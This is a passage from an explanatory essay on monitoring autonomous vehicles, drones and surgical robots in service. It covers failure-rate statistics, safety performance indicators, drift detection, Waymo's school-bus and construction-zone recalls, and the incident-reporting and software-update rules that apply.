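| 3,000 cars, 10 hours a day each | 30,000 | 3 a day | 1 day |
| 200 drones, 3 hours a day each | 600 | 1 in 17 days | 50 days |
| 20 surgical robots, 2 hours a day each | 40 | 1 in 250 days | 750 days |

If the surgical robots fail undetected at three times the assumed rate, they will average three such failures a year (250 operating days) instead of one. But there is a one-in-five chance that they will have one or none in a given year, which would look normal. The robots need three years to collect as much evidence as the cars collect in a day, and a software update during that time would make the earlier counts weaker evidence. Their makers therefore can't wait for statistics. They have to pool records from every hospital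 and investigate each unexplained event.

The calculation also depends on someone noticing every failure. If only a third of the failures that the monitor misses leave a trace, the maker will count three on a day when there were nine, and three is the number predicted. A high count can still show that the estimate is wrong, but the maker can't treat a low count as support for it without knowing what share of failures it finds.

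Two independent reviews of the same recordings can give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. If one review finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and ten appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The reviews found 25 different failures between them, so an estimated five were missed. The true number is higher if both reviews tend to overlook the same kinds of failure.

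### Safety performance indicators

The safety-case standard UL 4600 calls for *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). Koopman describes an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

For a delivery drone, the claim might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the landing zones it accepts contain a road. The safety performance indicator (SPI) would be the share of accepted zones in which a later review finds a road. For a surgical robot, the claim might be that the instrument never pulls on an artery with more than 1.5 newtons, and the SPI would be the number of times it exceeded that force.

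Safety performance indicators (SPIs) can track specific behaviors that general figures, such as crashes per million miles, do not separate out. A robotaxi company could halve its crash rate while its cars became worse at stopping for school buses. An SPI for school buses would show the decline, provided that the count did not depend on the software under test. This condition matters because a perception network that never detects a pedestrian cannot record that the car nearly hit them.

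### Near misses and recordings

Crashes are rare, so makers also record near misses, such as hard braking, very small gaps to other road users, aborted landings and sudden takeovers by a surgeon. If 1 in 500 failures to detect a pedestrian ends in a collision, a fleet will usually have hundreds of near misses before its first crash.

Software can find some missed detections by working backwards through a recording. When a pedestrian is ten metres away, the network will usually recognise her. A program can then trace her position back through earlier frames and mark those in which the network should have detected her but didn't. This finds late detections with little effort, but it doesn't find people whom the network never detected. Finding them requires another sensor or a person to review the recording.

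Near misses predict crashes only if the two have similar causes. Cruise could have counted hard-braking events for years without learning that its cars might keep driving with a person underneath. Records can also be incomplete, as Tesla's were for crashes in poor visibility.

### Detecting drift without labels

*Drift* is a change over time in the data a network receives or in how well the network performs. Most data collected in service has no labels, so a maker usually can't measure the error rate directly. To look for drift, it can instead compare the distribution of inputs, outputs or alarm scores in service with the distribution during validation.

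A simple measure is the *population stability index*. An analyst sorts the scores into bins and compares the share in each bin during validation, *q*, with the share in service, *p*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose 80 per cent of a monitor's alarm scores were low during validation, 15 per cent were medium and 5 per cent were high. In service, the shares are 60, 25 and 15 per cent. The three terms are 0.058, 0.051 and 0.110, which add up to 0.22. By a common rule of thumb, a total above 0.1 is worth investigating and one above 0.25 is a major change.

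Such a change does not prove failure, because the fleet may have expanded to a snowy city where the network works well. A network can also become less safe while its inputs look the same, for example when a city changes what a road sign means or an update changes how the software responds to a familiar scene.

Makers can also estimate accuracy from the network's own confidence scores. If the scores are reliable, an average of 0.97 implies errors on about 3 per cent of inputs. But the scores can be misleading in new conditions, when makers most need the estimate.

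People still have to label some data to find the failures that monitors miss. If a network makes an error in one of every 10,000 frames, a random sample of 10,000 frames will contain about one error. Makers can find errors faster by choosing frames where two networks disagree or where a monitor almost raised an alarm. The error rate in such a sample will be too high unless the analyst corrects for how the frames were chosen.

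### Running a new model in the background

Before a new network takes control, it can run in *shadow mode*, receiving live data while the old network operates the machine. The maker records where the two disagree. Shadow mode is even more useful for a new monitor, because the maker can count its false alarms per hour in real service before letting it apply the brakes.

Makers of surgical robots with learned controllers could partly make up for their small fleets by running a controller in the background while surgeons steer ordinary robots, which perform millions of operations a year. They could then compare the controller's proposed movements with the surgeon's.

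The comparison is limited because the new network never has to deal with the results of its own actions. If the surgeon pulls the tissue left and the controller would have pulled it right, nobody learns what the tissue would have done next. There can also be too many disagreements to review. If each car in the fleet of 3,000 produced one per hour of driving, there would be 30,000 a day, so software has to select those that seem most serious, and it may discard ones that matter.

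### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for school buses after a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The cars had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and these had not caused the problem before the release. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and as a result it sometimes determined that a waiting car was in the way.

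A monitor that detects unfamiliar images would probably not have helped, since the report attributes the fault to the car's decision to move, not to its view of the bus. A simple rule might have caught the error by requiring a car that has stopped for a school bus to stay still until the lights go off and the arm folds back. The car would need to detect the lights and the arm reliably, and the rule would need exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car on. The report does not state whether Waymo's cars already had such a rule.

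Waymo's field monitoring found the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the bus. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. An internal committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and it reached every car between 5 and 17 November. At the roughly two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks from the first known event to the end of the update.

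NHTSA learned from the media that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on 17 October, describes how the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off. The agency had only one report, but it concluded from the fleet's mileage that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. Waymo eventually linked the fault to 12 police citations from between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December, after all of them had received a software update.

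### Did the school-bus update work?

Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, contradicts the district's letter by placing all 19 after the update. Some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software, because the rollout continued until 17 November.

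The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. An NHTSA official asked in an email whether the company would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Pausing for a few hours a day would have cost Waymo some business, but it would have limited the risk while the company collected evidence that the update worked.

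NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered no, and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

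The car stopped and asked for help, which was a safe fallback, but the answer it received was wrong. An on-board check could have rejected that answer if the car's sensors still showed an extended stop arm, or it could have asked a second assistant. Waiting longer beside a school bus would have done little harm. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include what the car's software had detected, and the agency has not determined the probable cause.

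In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The problem therefore persisted, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query opened about 50 weeks later. If incidents had continued at the same rate, more than four-fifths of them would have come after the update.

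To judge the update, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA had asked for each car's number of encounters in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Wilson reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it and acts on it.

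### Flooded roads, construction zones and the freeway ban

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. A perception monitor would have had nothing to correct. The car lacked a suitable response, such as stopping whenever it detected water it might not be able to cross. The same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The change took hours instead of weeks because it needed no new driving software.

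The construction-zone failures proved harder to stop. The events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and those of October and November from Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones | Restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars recognise and respond to closures |
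| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Restricts freeway driving again, decides on a recall, updates the software from 16 June and resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more cars enter closed lanes | Updates the software on 6 November |
| A few days later | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones | Files another recall on 19 November |

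The Phoenix closures were planned, so a conventional check could have compared each route with a current list of closed ramps, as a geofence does. That check depends on road authorities publishing accurate lists and would miss closures that start without notice. Waymo's later changes included better identification of planned construction zones.

Waymo attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Each cause calls for a different monitor. If the car did not recognise the zone, an independent lidar check for rows of cones might have raised an alarm. If it recognised the zone but drove in to avoid something else, a perception monitor would have found no error. A rule against crossing a row of cones could have stopped the car, but crossing may sometimes be safer than hitting a stationary vehicle.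 The report does not identify which cause applied to each car.

Once one car had entered a closed lane, Waymo could also have barred the others from that stretch of road. This would not have prevented the first entry, and without knowing when each of the seven cars entered, we can't say how many of the other six it would have stopped.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", because cars kept entering active construction zones after earlier restrictions and corrections. A car that appeared to try to get around a police traffic break also contributed to the decision. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways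 After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also stopped freeway driving outside California, although the order did not require it.

Waymo's two November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. According to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy when it filed the recall.

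### What makers have to report

The school-bus case exposed a gap in US reporting rules. NHTSA's standing order on automated driving requires companies to report crashes, but not cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA had to ask separately for video of incidents that were not reportable under the order. By contrast, when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA.

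The main duties differ in what triggers a report and how quickly it is due:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025 | Crashes involving automated driving | Five days for serious ones, monthly for many minor ones |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Safety-critical occurrences, plus regular reports on performance in service | Short-term and periodic reports |
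| EU aviation occurrence reporting | Occurrences that pose a significant safety risk, with exemptions for many light drones unless someone is seriously hurt or a crewed aircraft is involved | 72 hours |
| FAA Part 107, for small drones | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to other property | Ten days |
| FDA medical device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | Usually 30 days for manufacturers |
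| EU Medical Device Regulation | Serious incidents, and significant rises in less serious ones | Usually 15 days for serious incidents |

The medical rules cover more events than the American rules for cars and drones, because a manufacturer may have to report a malfunction even if it harmed nobody. If a fault makes a surgical robot's arm jump a centimetre and miss an artery, the manufacturer will probably have to report it. Part 107 requires no report if a delivery drone mistakes a road for grass and lands between two cars without damage. The EU's duty to report trends in device incidents is the closest of these rules to an SPI, since it concerns changes in how often incidents happen and not only individual events.

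California's updated rules for autonomous vehicles include broader data reporting and more enforcement tools, according to Sierra Daily News. They also let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter.

More reports do not necessarily give a clear picture of failures. For example, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, nearly all about robots that surgeons steered. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Common malfunctions included broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient, electrical arcing, and instruments that moved unexpectedly. In some cases, the team had to restart the robot or finish the operation without it.

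The study could identify recurring kinds of malfunction, which helps in designing monitors, but it could not reliably show how often the robots caused harm. Hospitals fail to report many events, many reports are incomplete, and a report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it. A maker can avoid some of these problems by automatically recording every operation, so that it can count both malfunctions and operations.

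### Who approves an update?

A US carmaker does not need NHTSA's approval to change its software, so Waymo could install its school-bus update more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Wilson reports that Waymo considers the recall process poorly suited to software that it improves continuously. The company has a point, since a recall designed for replacing faulty parts adds little once every car has the new software. But an update caused the school-bus fault in the first place, and later updates did not keep cars out of closed lanes. Fast installation makes it more important to check afterwards whether an update worked.

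Countries that approve vehicles before sale have more control. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates and to determine whether each update affects the vehicle's approved properties. If it does, the manufacturer must involve the approval authority before the update reaches customers. European drone operators in the "specific" category must apply for an updated authorisation before significantly changing the operation or the measures that reduce its risk.

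For medical devices, the FDA can approve certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The manufacturer describes the planned changes, the tests each one must pass, and how they would affect the device's benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. For example, software that tracks surgical instruments with a camera could have a plan for learning to recognise new instruments. The plan could require a minimum score on the new instruments and no loss of accuracy on the old ones. Adding the ability to cut tissue would need a new submission.

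A good plan would also include retesting the monitor after each change. In simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, further training of the network made the monitor less effective, which checking only the network's accuracy could miss.

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency's discussion paper on generative AI considers repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for drift. This approach makes sense for software that millions of patients use, where errors would soon appear in the data, but it would work poorly for 20 surgical robots, because the same error might take years to appear in their service data.

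### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case written only once, before release, may no longer describe the system after a few updates. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed using data from operation to revise the safety case throughout a system's life. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly proposes that developers keep each component's written assumptions and guarantees under version control and revise them as the model, its training data, its operating domain and the runtime evidence change.

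A robotaxi's safety case might include the claim that the car stays still beside a school bus until the stop arm folds back. It would link that claim to the tests behind it, the software version they covered, and a safety performance indicator (SPI) that counts early departures per encounter. When the software version changed, the old test results would be marked for review. If the SPI crossed its threshold, the company would have to take an action agreed in advance, such as avoiding school routes at certain hours, until it had new evidence for the claim.

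Constant revision has risks. A company under commercial pressure could respond to a breached limit by loosening it, and a regulator would struggle to assess a document that changes every week. Regulators could reduce both problems by letting companies tighten limits freely but requiring outside approval to loosen them. They could also require companies to keep every earlier version, so that an investigator can see which claims were in force at the time of a crash.
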